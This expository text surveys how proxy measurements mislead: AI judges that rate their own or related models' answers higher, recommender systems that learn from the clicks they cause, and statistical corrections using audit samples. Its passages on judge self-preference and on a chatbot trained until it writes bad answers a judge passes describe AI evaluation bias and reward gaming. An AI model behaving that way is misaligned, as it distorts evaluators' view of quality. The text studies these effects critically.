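Agreement between AI judges and people also can't reveal a weakness they share. In the medical study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. If hurried people also prefer long answers, a judge's bias towards length would increase its agreement with them. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four AI judges and found that three were biased towards length and one was not. It warns that overall agreement with people can hide such differences.

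### Do AI judges favour their own answers?

Self-preference means that a judge rates its own text above text that people consider equally good. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. In one test, which needed no human ratings, two models compared the same pair of summaries, one written by each. If the models agree about quality, their probabilities of choosing their own summary should add up to 1. The sum was above 1 for every pair of models. Different tastes could also produce this result, since a model presumably writes the kind of summary it rates highly.

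GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at telling its own summaries from those written by people, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing better, the models' preference for it increased with their recognition. The researchers suspected that recognition causes the preference but acknowledged that a correlation cannot prove this.

A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, checked this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, a small Qwen judge gave its own wrong answers a 30.0% chance of winning, but it gave other models' wrong answers a chance 6.5 percentage points higher, so the 30.0% was not evidence of favouritism. On open-ended requests,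 a larger Qwen judge did favour its own inferior answers, by 11.9 points. Across four earlier studies that they reproduced, about half of the results lost statistical significance.

The judges in that experiment were mostly older or smaller models. Ansari and colleagues tested eight recent models on 620 questions from practising clinicians. Each model answered every question and then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by margins ranging from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

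Every judge ranks the same answers, so a model can't appear biased merely by writing well. The comparison slightly exaggerates the bias, because a judge that moves its own answer up pushes the other seven down, and part of the gap therefore comes from the other judges' self-preference. If all judges were equally biased, each would be moving its own answer up by about 1.07 places.

The choice of measure can reverse a finding about whether a model favors its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but it is a strict grader in general. When it had to rank the answers, it put its own above 93.7% of the competition.

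Explicit recognition does not seem to drive self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. A different kind of label did affect scores in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, which left no writing style to recognise. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for quality and strictness and excluded two judges that used just two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings. Selections labelled "your own" averaged about 4.9 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for those labelled "another language model", whichever model had really made them.

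These experiments suggest that judges respond mainly to familiar style and content, and can also respond to being told that the work is theirs. Hiding the author removes only the second effect. We also don't know how often the medical judges were wrong about their own answers, because without the physicians' review there is no outside standard.

### Related models and shared mistakes

Choosing a different judge from the same company may not remove the bias. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models, and no judge assessed its own text. Qwen judges gave Qwen answers 62.0% of the available support, while judges from other families gave them 54.4%. For Yi answers, the figures were 49.7% from Yi judges and 42.1% from the others. Both families gained 7.6 points from a related judge. Simply comparing how a judge treats its own family with how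 it treats the others would have put Qwen's bias at 16 points and Yi's at about zero, only because Qwen writes better answers.

The advantage averaged 6.7 points across the four families, which is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of one version of the AlpacaEval leaderboard. Part of the advantage may come from familiarity, because each word of a related model's text was about twice as predictable to the judges as a word from another family's text. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

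Li and others described a related problem, preference leakage, which begins during training. A developer trains a new model on text from an older one, then uses the older model, or a closely related one, as the judge. The new model can score highly by imitating patterns it learned from that text. Awuni and colleagues distinguish this problem from the one they study because it depends on where the training data came from.

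Two models can also be similar without coming from the same model family. Goel and others found in 2025 that AI judges favour models that function like them. Shared mistakes are enough to cause this. Suppose a judge has the wrong answer to 20% of questions. Model A gives the same wrong answers, while model B is wrong on a different 20%. The judge marks A right every time and B right only 60% of the time, although both are 80% accurate.

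A panel of judges helps only if the judges make different mistakes, and Kohli's panel of nine models was worth only about two independent votes. Awuni and colleagues found that replacing a balanced panel with a different mix of model families changed 18.5% of the outcomes.

Researchers compare search engines by checking whether the documents they return are relevant. Language models now do some of this grading and also help decide which documents an engine returns, so a model can end up grading its own choices. Suppose such a model judges relevance correctly 80% of the time. Its choices match its own grades 100% of the time. A better engine that is right 95% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, matches those grades only 77% of the time and appears much worse.

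One defence of AI grading is that a grader can spend more computing power on each document than a search engine can, since the engine has to sort through a vast number quickly. The extra computation helps when the engine's mistakes come from processing documents too quickly, but it does little when the model has misinterpreted what the searcher wants, because it will probably make the same mistake when grading.

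## Recommenders that learn from the clicks they cause

A recommender system chooses which videos, products or posts to show each person. Early systems learned from star ratings, but most now learn from implicit feedback, such as clicks, purchases and watch time. The people producing these labels don't think of themselves as annotators and aren't trying to describe anything accurately. Castells and Jannach (2023) point out in *Recommender Systems* that someone who bought an item did not necessarily like it.

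A recommender picks a few items from a large catalogue to show people, who can click only on those items unless they search for others. The company records each click as a positive label, trains the next version of the recommender on most of these labels and tests it on the rest. That version then picks the next items to show.

When a recommender learns from the clicks it causes, items it rarely shows collect few clicks however good they are, just as areas without patrols produce few crime records. This is called exposure bias. Clicks are also an unreliable sign of quality, because people click on things they later regret.

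### A thousand impressions

Suppose a news site shows readers one of two headlines, A or B, 1,000 times per round. Readers click on A 10% of the time and regret half of those clicks, because the article isn't what the headline led them to expect. They click on B 8% of the time and regret none of those clicks. In the first round, the site shows A 90% of the time. In each later round, it shows each headline in proportion to its clicks in the previous round.

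In the first round, A gets 90 clicks from 900 impressions and B gets 8 from 100. A therefore has 92% of the clicks and gets 92% of the next round's impressions. Each round multiplies the ratio of A's impressions to B's by 10/8.

| Round | A's share of impressions | Click rate | Offline hit rate of "predict A" | Clicks without regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.80% | 92% | 53.0 |
| 2 | 92% | 9.84% | 93% | 52.4 |
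| 5 | 96% | 9.91% | 96% | 51.3 |
| 10 | 99% | 9.97% | 99% | 50.4 |
| Long run | 100% | 10% | 100% | 50 |
| Showing only B | 0% | 8% | 0% | 80 |

The hit rate is the share of recorded clicks that a model would have predicted. A model that always predicts A gets a higher hit rate each round because clicks on B disappear from the record. Both the site's scores rise while readers make fewer clicks they are glad they made. If the site switched to B, the clicks readers are glad they made would rise to 80, but the click rate would drop to 8%, so the change would look like a failure.

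Here the site has to correct for both exposure and what a click means. It could correct for exposure by dividing each headline's clicks by its share of impressions, which estimates how many clicks it would get from all 1,000. It could correct for meaning by asking readers which clicks they regret.

| First-round data | As recorded | Divided by share of impressions |
|---|---|---|
| All clicks | A 90, B 8 | A 100, B 80 |
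| Clicks without regret | A 45, B 8 | A 50, B 80 |

Even if the site had a record of every regret, headline A would still lead by 45 to 8 until the site adjusted for how often it had shown each headline.

### What repeated retraining does

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated the loop with 100 users whose true tastes the researchers knew. Ten new items appeared at each step, and each user chose one item. The choice depended on how much the user expected to like an item and how high the recommender had ranked it.

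They compared four ordinary methods, such as recommending whatever is most popular, with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on users' true tastes. In one version, each system trained once, after 50 steps. In another, it trained after ten steps and then retrained at each of the remaining 90.

To measure how alike people's choices became, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the user the system considered most similar. They divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one of them had chosen. Two users with ten items each, five of them in common, would score 5/15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should make some of the same choices, so the researchers looked for overlap beyond what ideal recommendations produced.

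When the systems trained only once, the overlap in users' behaviour rose slightly above its level under ideal recommendations and then fell back. With repeated retraining, all four ordinary methods pushed it above that level, and it kept growing without a matching gain for users. Users who got less value than ideal recommendations would have given them tended to be those whose behaviour had become most like their neighbour's. This is a correlation, and unusual tastes that the system can't represent might cause both the lost value and the increased similarity.

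People can become more alike even as each of them consumes a wider variety. Suppose ten listeners each play only one artist, and no two play the same one. If a recommender gets them all to play the same three artists, the number of artists each person plays rises from one to three, while the number played across the group falls from ten to three.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, found a similar pattern in simulations based on Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening histories. They varied how often people followed recommendations instead of choosing for themselves. When people followed recommendations more often, each person could end up with a wider variety of items by the end of the simulation, while demand across the group often became more concentrated. How much more concentrated it became depended on the recommender and the data.

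However, when Barlacchi and colleagues kept the rate of following recommendations fixed and tracked simulated people over time, individual variety fell with every recommender. A person who followed recommendations could therefore have more variety than someone who ignored them and still have less than before. The recommender may not cause the whole decline, since the rate of following it mainly affected the level of variety and not how variety changed over time. When the simulated people choose for themselves, 40% of their options come from what they have consumed most often, which could also narrow their choices.

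### Testing a new system on an old system's clicks

A company can test a new recommender online, by giving it to a random group of users, or offline, by checking how well it predicts clicks already on record. Offline tests are cheap, and most academic researchers have no platform for online tests. But the recorded clicks favour recommenders similar to the one that collected them. Chaney and colleagues give the example of MovieLens, a popular research dataset from a website that recommends films using the ratings of people with similar tastes. Methods that work the same way will probably do better on its data.

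Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis argue in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2020) that a very small number of heavily promoted items can reverse the result of an offline test. Simpson's paradox occurs when a pattern that appears within groups of data vanishes or reverses once the groups are combined.

Suppose a film site promotes ten films so heavily that they receive 300 of the 1,000 clicks in a test set. Recommender X predicts 80% of the clicks on those ten films and 10% of the other clicks. Recommender Y predicts 40% and 20%. X wins by 310 correct predictions to 260, although Y predicts twice as many of the other 700 clicks. If the site had shown every film equally often, the ten films might have received only 50 of the 1,000 clicks. Y would then have won by 210 to 135.

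Their remedy is to group the recorded feedback by how likely the old system was to show each item, and to account for these groups when scoring a new recommender. They tested it on two datasets, Yahoo! and Coat, that include ratings of randomly chosen items. Their method's rankings of recommenders matched the rankings from random items better than the standard offline test's did, by 14% on Yahoo! and 40% on Coat.

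Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) got a more favourable result for offline tests in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, where they ran eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. Recommenders that did better offline generally recommended items that users rated more highly. Beyond a certain point, though, offline gains brought very little improvement online. The ranking of the recommenders also changed with the amount of data they started with.

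But Krauth and colleagues drew their offline data uniformly at random, which removed exposure bias, and their simulated users reported how much they liked each item. The experiment shows that offline tests can work without the loop's two problems, both of which affect a company that tests on its own click records. The diminishing returns are still a useful warning, since *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) argues that most of the field still chases tiny gains in performance.

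### Three ways to correct for exposure

The most direct remedy is to show some people randomly chosen items. Earlier clicks then don't affect which items appear, so an item's click rate is a fair estimate. But this makes recommendations worse. On the two-headline site, random choice would yield 90 clicks per 1,000 impressions instead of 100, and the site would need about 3,200 impressions of each headline for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 8%. In a real catalogue, most items don't interest a given person, so random choice would worsen recommendations far more. Jadidinejad and colleagues doubt that users would tolerate it.

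Random exposure also can't undo the effect of recommendations on people's tastes. *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems* (Khritankov and Pilkevich, 2021) models users whose interest in an item grows when they click on it and weakens when they ignore it. Their interests kept drifting further from where they started even when the recommendations were random, though more slowly. Adding random noise to interests did not stop the drift, which stayed within limits only if users sometimes lost interest and started afresh.

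A company can instead keep its normal recommendations and correct the data afterwards. Inverse-propensity weighting counts each click as

1 / (probability that the system would show this item to this person)

A first-round click on A counts as 1/0.9, or 1.11, and a click on B as 1/0.1, or 10. The weighted totals are 100 for A and 80 for B, as in the right-hand column of the earlier table. This is the same idea as weighting crime records by the chance of a patrol.

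But this weighting makes estimates for rarely shown items very unstable. Once B gets only 1% of impressions, it appears ten times per round and each click on it counts as 100. The correct estimate is 80, but there is a 43% chance that nobody clicks and the estimate is 0, a 38% chance of one click and an estimate of 100, and a 19% chance of an estimate of 200 or more.

The company also has to know the probabilities. Researchers usually have to estimate them because few public datasets include random recommendations, and a small error in a tiny probability changes the weight a great deal. For this reason, Jadidinejad and colleagues sort feedback into groups so that no single click gets its own weight.

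Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, designed a correction for systems that retrain repeatedly. They describe two film fans, one who likes drama and horror and one who likes drama and science fiction. If the system happens to show both a drama first, both rate it highly, so the system keeps showing them dramas and treats them as having the same taste.

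Their method estimates how people would rate an item if the choice to show it had not depended on earlier ratings. It adjusts how much each recorded rating counts in training, using the probability that the system would recommend the item given all the data it had at that moment. The company can compute this probability because it runs the system. An earlier weighting method needed each item's overall chance of being seen at each step, and estimating that requires data collected over a long period. The new method also works when a system may show each item to a person only once, a rule that violates the assumptions of ordinary inverse-propensity weighting.

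In simulations, the method improved recommendations more than earlier corrections did, but Krauth, Wang and Jordan did not test it on a real platform. It assumes that past ratings influence later recommendations only through the system's own predictions, which might not be true in practice. If editors also feature whatever is doing well, for example, the company would have to account for their choices too.

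All three remedies aim to estimate what people would have clicked on if exposure had been different. On the two-headline site, a perfect estimate would still favour A, because readers do click on it more often.

### Clicks that people don't endorse

In early 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared this ranking with what users said they wanted in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. Each user saw both sets mixed in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

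| Algorithm's tweets compared with the latest tweets | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Users want to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Users want to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the tweet's author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so engagement was of some use as a guide. But they preferred the political tweets they would have seen in date order to the ones the algorithm chose. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so a company that tracked only time spent would have seen no problem. The study covers a single moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

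*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models how this can happen even if the platform only wants to make people happy. It compares the platform to a party host who refills a guest's empty bowl of crisps, although the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been the right decision.

Each user in the model has a reflective self, which decides whether to visit, and an impulsive self, which can prolong the visit.

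- v is the average value of an item to the considered self.
- W is the value of whatever the user could be doing instead.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the considered self wants another.
- p is the chance that an item is so tempting that the user moves on to the next one without thinking.

If the user visits at all, the expected results are

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

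The first part of each formula covers the time when the considered self is enjoying the visit. The second covers the time after it has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going. The results below use v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.9, p = 0 | 10 | 10 |
| q = 0.9, p = 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| q = 0.9, p = 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| q = 0.9, p = 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
| q = 0.9, p = 0.95 | 0 (the user stops visiting) | 0 |
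| q = 0.95, p = 0 | 20 | 20 |

The length of a visit doesn't show how much the user gained from it, since a visit of 20 items can have a value of 20 to the user or none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only how tempting its content is, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net value of zero. Beyond that setting the user quits, so engagement rises steadily as content becomes more tempting and then collapses. If more tempting content is also more valuable, engagement and value can rise together up to a point.

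Engagement can also mislead when users don't regret their choices, because a click doesn't record how much someone enjoyed an item. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that shows two items at a time, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items have the same average value for everyone, while a few users love niche items and the rest mildly dislike them. If the fans are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by never showing a niche item, so it never finds out who the fans are.

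Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that shows one item of each kind and switches to two popular ones if the user's choices suggest they are not a fan. For a platform that gives the future nearly as much weight as the present (a discount factor of 0.99), the mixed policy lowers engagement by only 0.12% and raises users' utility by 53.4%. For a platform that counts only the current visit, it would lower engagement by 10.6% and raise utility by 29.3%.

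Engagement hardly changes because users already pick a popular item 84% of the time, which leaves little room for more clicks. The large gain in utility depends on how the model defines fans. The rarer they are, the more each one benefits. If 1% of users are fans, a niche item is worth 99 to each of them and a popular one is worth 1. Besbes and colleagues also simulated other distributions of taste and still found that users lost a lot when the platform never showed niche items. The model also suggests that trying an unfamiliar item in one slot while keeping a safe choice in the other is a less risky way to explore than random exposure.

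### Asking people what they want

If clicks are a poor guide to what people value, a platform can ask them, but their answers are also a proxy. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about 20 tweets for each participant by how much that person had said they wanted to see each one. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side was about as common as in Twitter's selection.

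A feed based on stated preferences might show people more of what they already believe. The feed in the test had only 20 tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so the test could not show whether people would have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without an increase in tweets from the reader's own side.

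The wording of the question also matters. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues) tested three survey questions on a large video platform in 18 countries, with between 58,872 and 76,263 answers to each. One asked how likely people were to return for more posts like this. Answers to it correlated at 0.63 with answers about whether a video was worth the person's time, and at 0.58 with answers about whether it matched their interests. These correlations are well short of 1, so a platform that trained on a different question would get a somewhat different feed.

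Surveys have their own exposure problem, because people choose whether to answer. Bakhshi and colleagues asked their questions after random videos, including ones people had skipped, and gave more weight to answers from the kinds of people who rarely respond. This corrects for differences the platform can observe, such as age and activity, but not for differences in mood or patience.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He et al., 2026) describes a survey at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that asks, "Are you satisfied with this video?" The survey appears on about 0.5% of views, and people respond less than 2% of the time, so it collects fewer than 100 answers per million views. It appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or half the video, so it misses people who leave at once.

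To check that the survey was valid, Li and colleagues showed that satisfied viewers also engaged more with the video. This supports the survey only up to a point, since they had introduced it because engagement was an unreliable sign of satisfaction.

### Platform experiments in 2025 and 2026

Several companies have now trained recommenders on surveys or return visits and tested them on live users. The Kuaishou system ran for seven days in two parts of a video platform. In one part, the share of satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7%. In the other, satisfied answers rose by 0.5% and dissatisfied answers fell by 1.1%. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both, and a measure of seven-day retention rose by 0.04%.

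Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports larger effects. The company asked random viewers how well a video matched their interests and trained a small model to predict the answers. Viewers agreed with 48.3% of the matches identified by the company's older rules and 63.2% of those identified by the new model. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

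The improvement in ratings is weak evidence by itself because Meta had trained the model to predict answers to the same kind of question. The GPT-4o update had a similar weakness, since OpenAI both trained and tested it on users' thumbs-up clicks. The rise in engagement is more independent evidence, but it can't show that people were more satisfied.

*Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) assumes that satisfaction labels are themselves biased and tries to correct them, including in the Kuaishou system. It found small gains in seven-day tests and concluded that the correction had brought recommendations closer to "true user satisfaction". But it based this conclusion on retention, time in the app, watch time, views, likes, follows, comments and shares, which are mostly the signals that surveys were supposed to improve on.

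Other platforms use people's later behaviour as the target. Pinterest, where users save images to look at again, trained its system to predict whether they would come back to them. Returning to an image days later is less likely to be an impulse than clicking on it the first time. In a two-month test with about 12 million users per group, clicks on saved images during later visits rose by 0.95–1.42%, according to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025). Bakhshi and colleagues found that users' stated intention to return predicted next-day visits better than engagement or the other two survey questions did, and a ranking based on it improved retention in a 14-day test.

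In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the considered self decides whether to visit, so return visits contain information that visit length lacks. But a return visit shows only that visiting is worth more than nothing, since a user who gets a net value of 1 comes back just as reliably as one who gets 10. Real users may also return out of habit, which the model leaves out.

Retention can also improve for one group at another's expense. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) therefore tracked retention for both job seekers and companies during a four-week test on Wantedly Visit, a site that matches the two.

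Combining several measures into one target may not be enough either. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and community well-being, which compete for limited space and attention. When the target left out any of these goals, optimising it raised total value at first and then lowered it, as the system took resources away from the omitted goals.

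In the tests by Meta, by Kuaishou, and by Bakhshi and colleagues, engagement rose along with the survey or retention measure. Surveys may help a recommender find videos that people both enjoy and watch. But companies also have little reason to launch, or write about, a change that makes people happier but lowers engagement. None of these tests shows what a platform would do when, as on the two-headline site, the better choice for readers lowers the click rate from 10% to 8%.

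## Checking against measurements the process does not produce

The comment-labelling company discovered that its labels were getting worse only because two specialists relabelled some random comments. Those comments were an audit sample, a random set of items that someone labels using a trusted method, which the people and models under review can't influence. Showing random items to a few users provides a similar check on a recommender.

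### What an audit sample needs

Auditors should draw the sample at random from all the items and label it without seeing the model's answer or anyone else's labels. They should hide the sample from the people and models whose work it measures, and replace it before it becomes a target.

Many teams check only the items on which annotators or models disagree, because errors are common there. For *WhoSaidIt*, an expert reviewed such a subset and found that routine annotation had often caught only about half of the cases that deserved a label. This is a good way to find omissions, but it can't give an error rate for the whole dataset. Suppose a person and a model agree on 9,000 of 10,000 comments, and 5% of those shared labels are wrong. On the other 1,000, the person is wrong 40% of the time. Checking only the disagreements would give an error rate of 40%, when the true rate is 8.5%, and would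 miss 450 of the 850 errors. Auditors can still sample disagreements more heavily if every item has a known chance of selection and they weight the results accordingly, as with the crime records.

An auditor who sees the model's answer may anchor on it, as annotators do. If the model mislabels 20% of comments and the auditor misses half of those mistakes, the measured error rate will be 10%.

The problem is worse when a model supplies the trusted labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested AI judges on 54 directories of code. Human experts had scored 15, and a model calibrated against those experts had scored the other 39. So for most of the directories, a judge that agrees with the reference labels is agreeing with another model, which the paper acknowledges is a weakness.

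Annotators who recognise an audit item can take special care over it, as they can with gold items. If they are wrong 15% of the time when they hurry and 5% when they are careful, the audited error rate will be 5%. A model has a similar advantage if the audit items were in its training data.

Reusing an audit sample to choose between pipelines inflates the winner's score, even when no one is trying to game the audit. Suppose the company tries 50 versions of its pipeline, all with a true accuracy of 78%, and keeps the one that scores best on the same 400 audit items. If chance affects each version independently, the winner will score about 83%. Versions that make many of the same mistakes would gain less, but the company needs new items to find out how much of the lead is real.

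### Correcting machine labels with a few trusted ones

A company may have machine labels for every item and trusted labels for only a few hundred. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two by measuring the machine's average error on the audited items and subtracting it from the machine's overall average:

corrected average = machine average on all items − average of (machine label − trusted label) on audited items

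With n audited items and N machine-labelled ones, the 95% interval is

± 1.96 × √(variance of (machine − trusted) / n + variance of machine labels / N)

Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the difference estimator.

Suppose an AI judge passes 90% of 10,000 chatbot answers. On 400 audited answers it also passes 90%, but people pass only 78%. The judge passes 14% of the audited answers that people fail, and people pass 2% that the judge fails, so the judge's average error is 12 points and the corrected estimate is 90 − 12 = 78%. The variance of the difference is 0.16 − 0.12² = 0.1456, which gives an interval of about ±3.8 points. The 400 human labels alone would give the same estimate with an interval of ±4.1 points. Reaching ±3.8 points without the judge would take about 460 human labels, so the 10,000 machine labels reduced the number of human labels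 needed by about 60.

A judge that errs often saves little human work, and it can even make the estimate less precise. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the machine labels an adjustable weight, λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the result as

corrected average = λ × machine average + average of (trusted label − λ × machine label) on audited items

With a weight of 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and with a weight of 1 it is the original formula. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased, and with a suitable weight it is at least as precise as an estimate from human labels alone. Throughout the table, people pass 78% of 400 audited answers.

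| Passed only by the judge | Passed only by people | Original interval | Interval with the best weight | Human labels needed to match the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | ±1.9 | ±1.8 | About 2,000 |
| 14% | 2% | ±3.8 | ±3.6 | About 510 |
| 17% | 5% | ±4.5 | ±4.0 | About 420 |

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. The judge in the main example passes 97.4% of the answers that people pass, but also 63.6% of those they reject. The simplest correction of this kind is

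true pass rate = (0.900 − 0.636) / (0.974 − 0.636) = 78%

Both corrections assume that the audited answers resemble the rest. If developers train the chatbot until the judge passes 95% of its answers, subtracting the old 12-point correction gives an estimate that people would pass 83%. But the chatbot may have become better at writing bad answers that the judge passes, and people might pass fewer than before. Developers could only find this out with a new audit. The corrections also require a judge that was not tuned on the audit labels. If developers adjust its instructions until it matches those 400 labels, the audit will underestimate its error rate on other answers.

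### Can a model replace an annotator?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide whether a model can do an annotator's job. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test then leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the model match the other people's labels.

Suppose Ana and Ben mark a comment abusive, Carla marks it acceptable, and the model marks it abusive. When Carla is left out, the model matches both of the others and she matches neither, so only the model scores a success. When Ana is left out, she and the model each match Ben but not Carla, so both score a success. Over all the items, the model's success rate can be lower than the person's by up to 10 percentage points for crowdworkers and 20 for experts, to allow for the cost of human work. The model passes if it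 meets this standard, with statistical significance, against at least half of the people.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Success depended on the details of the task. On pictures of skin lesions, for example, the models passed when judging colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. Some of the public datasets may have been in the models' training data.

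The test does not use the true labels. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when labels are categories, the ideal model under their test always gives the annotators' majority answer. Suppose every annotator at the comment-labelling company marks a comment abusive only if it contains a swear word, and this rule gives the right label 70% of the time. A keyword filter using the same rule would match the annotators on every comment and pass. A model that was right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to theirs, would match them on only 68% of comments and fail.

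In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) test whether a model can blend into a group of annotators by replacing each person in turn with the model and checking whether Krippendorff's alpha stays about the same. The model passed on film ratings but not on judgements of political statements.

Both tests need the same people to label every item, which is rare in crowdsourcing. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and compares alpha before and after. By default, disagreement may grow by up to a tenth. On summaries where the human alpha was 0.60, for example, alpha could fall to 0.56 with the model included, but GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.54.

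Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and 71 of 201 combinations passed. In 49 of those 71, the model raised agreement, which they take as a sign that it may be better than another annotator from the same pool. That inference is reasonable if the annotators' errors are independent, but a model that has learned a shortcut the annotators share will also raise agreement.

The best evidence for Omar and colleagues' test comes from CIFAR-10H, a set of images with reference labels from outside the annotator pool. People were right 94% of the time on average. Nine combinations of model and prompting method were at least as accurate, and eight of them passed the test, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But people rarely make the same mistakes as each other when naming the object in a picture, so this result is weak evidence for tasks where they often share mistakes.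 Omar and colleagues accept that a bias common to people and models limits every test based on human labels, although their test still worked in a simulation of such a bias.

### Accurate labels, wrong conclusions

Researchers often label texts to compare groups, and a model can be accurate overall but wrong about the comparison. Suppose two parties' manifestos contain 1,000 sentences each, and 40% of each party's sentences are right-wing. A model labels the first party's sentences perfectly but wrongly marks 50 of the second party's sentences as right-wing. It is 97.5% accurate, yet its labels give 40% for the first party and 45% for the second, a statistically significant difference.

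Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often machine labels lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science and wrote 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. They had 18 models label the texts, with several prompts for each task, and tested each hypothesis once with the human labels and once with each set of machine labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the machine labels produced a false difference, missed a real one or reversed its direction.

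The error rate, averaged equally over hypotheses with and without a real difference, was 31% for the best models, 50% for the smallest, and 53% for random labels. On one task, some labels with an F1 score of 0.93 led to wrong conclusions half the time. Neither high agreement between the human annotators nor a pass on the alternative annotator test guaranteed sound conclusions.

A researcher who wants a particular result can also try different models and prompts until one combination produces it. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. When the choice was restricted to the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model and prompts in advance and reporting every combination.

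These rates may not carry over to other settings. The models are now old, and real projects would include harder cases because Baumann and colleagues dropped texts on which the human annotators disagreed. They also treated the result from the human labels as the truth, but results near the significance threshold, where the error rate was highest at close to 70%, could easily change with a new sample of texts.

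With 100 human labels and no machine labels, false differences appeared about 10% of the time, compared with 30–38% with uncorrected machine labels. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall error rate was about 20%. Statistical corrections related to prediction-powered inference also controlled false differences, but they raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected machine labels.

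On average, human labels alone did better than the corrections. This is surprising because a well-tuned correction should be at least as precise, but it is possibly because a small sample gives only a rough estimate of how much weight to give the machine labels. The tasks were also small, with at most 10,000 texts each, so 1,000 human labels could cover up to 70% of a dataset and leave little for machine labels to add.

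### When the experts are unreliable

An audit needs trusted labels, but experts can disagree badly even after careful training. In *All that Glitters*, Hardy (2025) studied ratings of mathematics lessons in American primary schools. The 63 raters had passed a certification exam and met every two weeks to keep their standards aligned. Even so, the correlation between two raters' scores for the same lessons ranged from 0.19 to 0.47 across 13 aspects of teaching.

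Hardy trained a family of small language models on lesson transcripts and these ratings. On all 13 aspects, the models matched a randomly chosen rater better than another rater did. A model can beat human raters in this comparison just by being less noisy. If two raters correlate at 0.27 because both are noisy, a perfect measure of teaching would correlate at about √0.27, or 0.52, with either of them.

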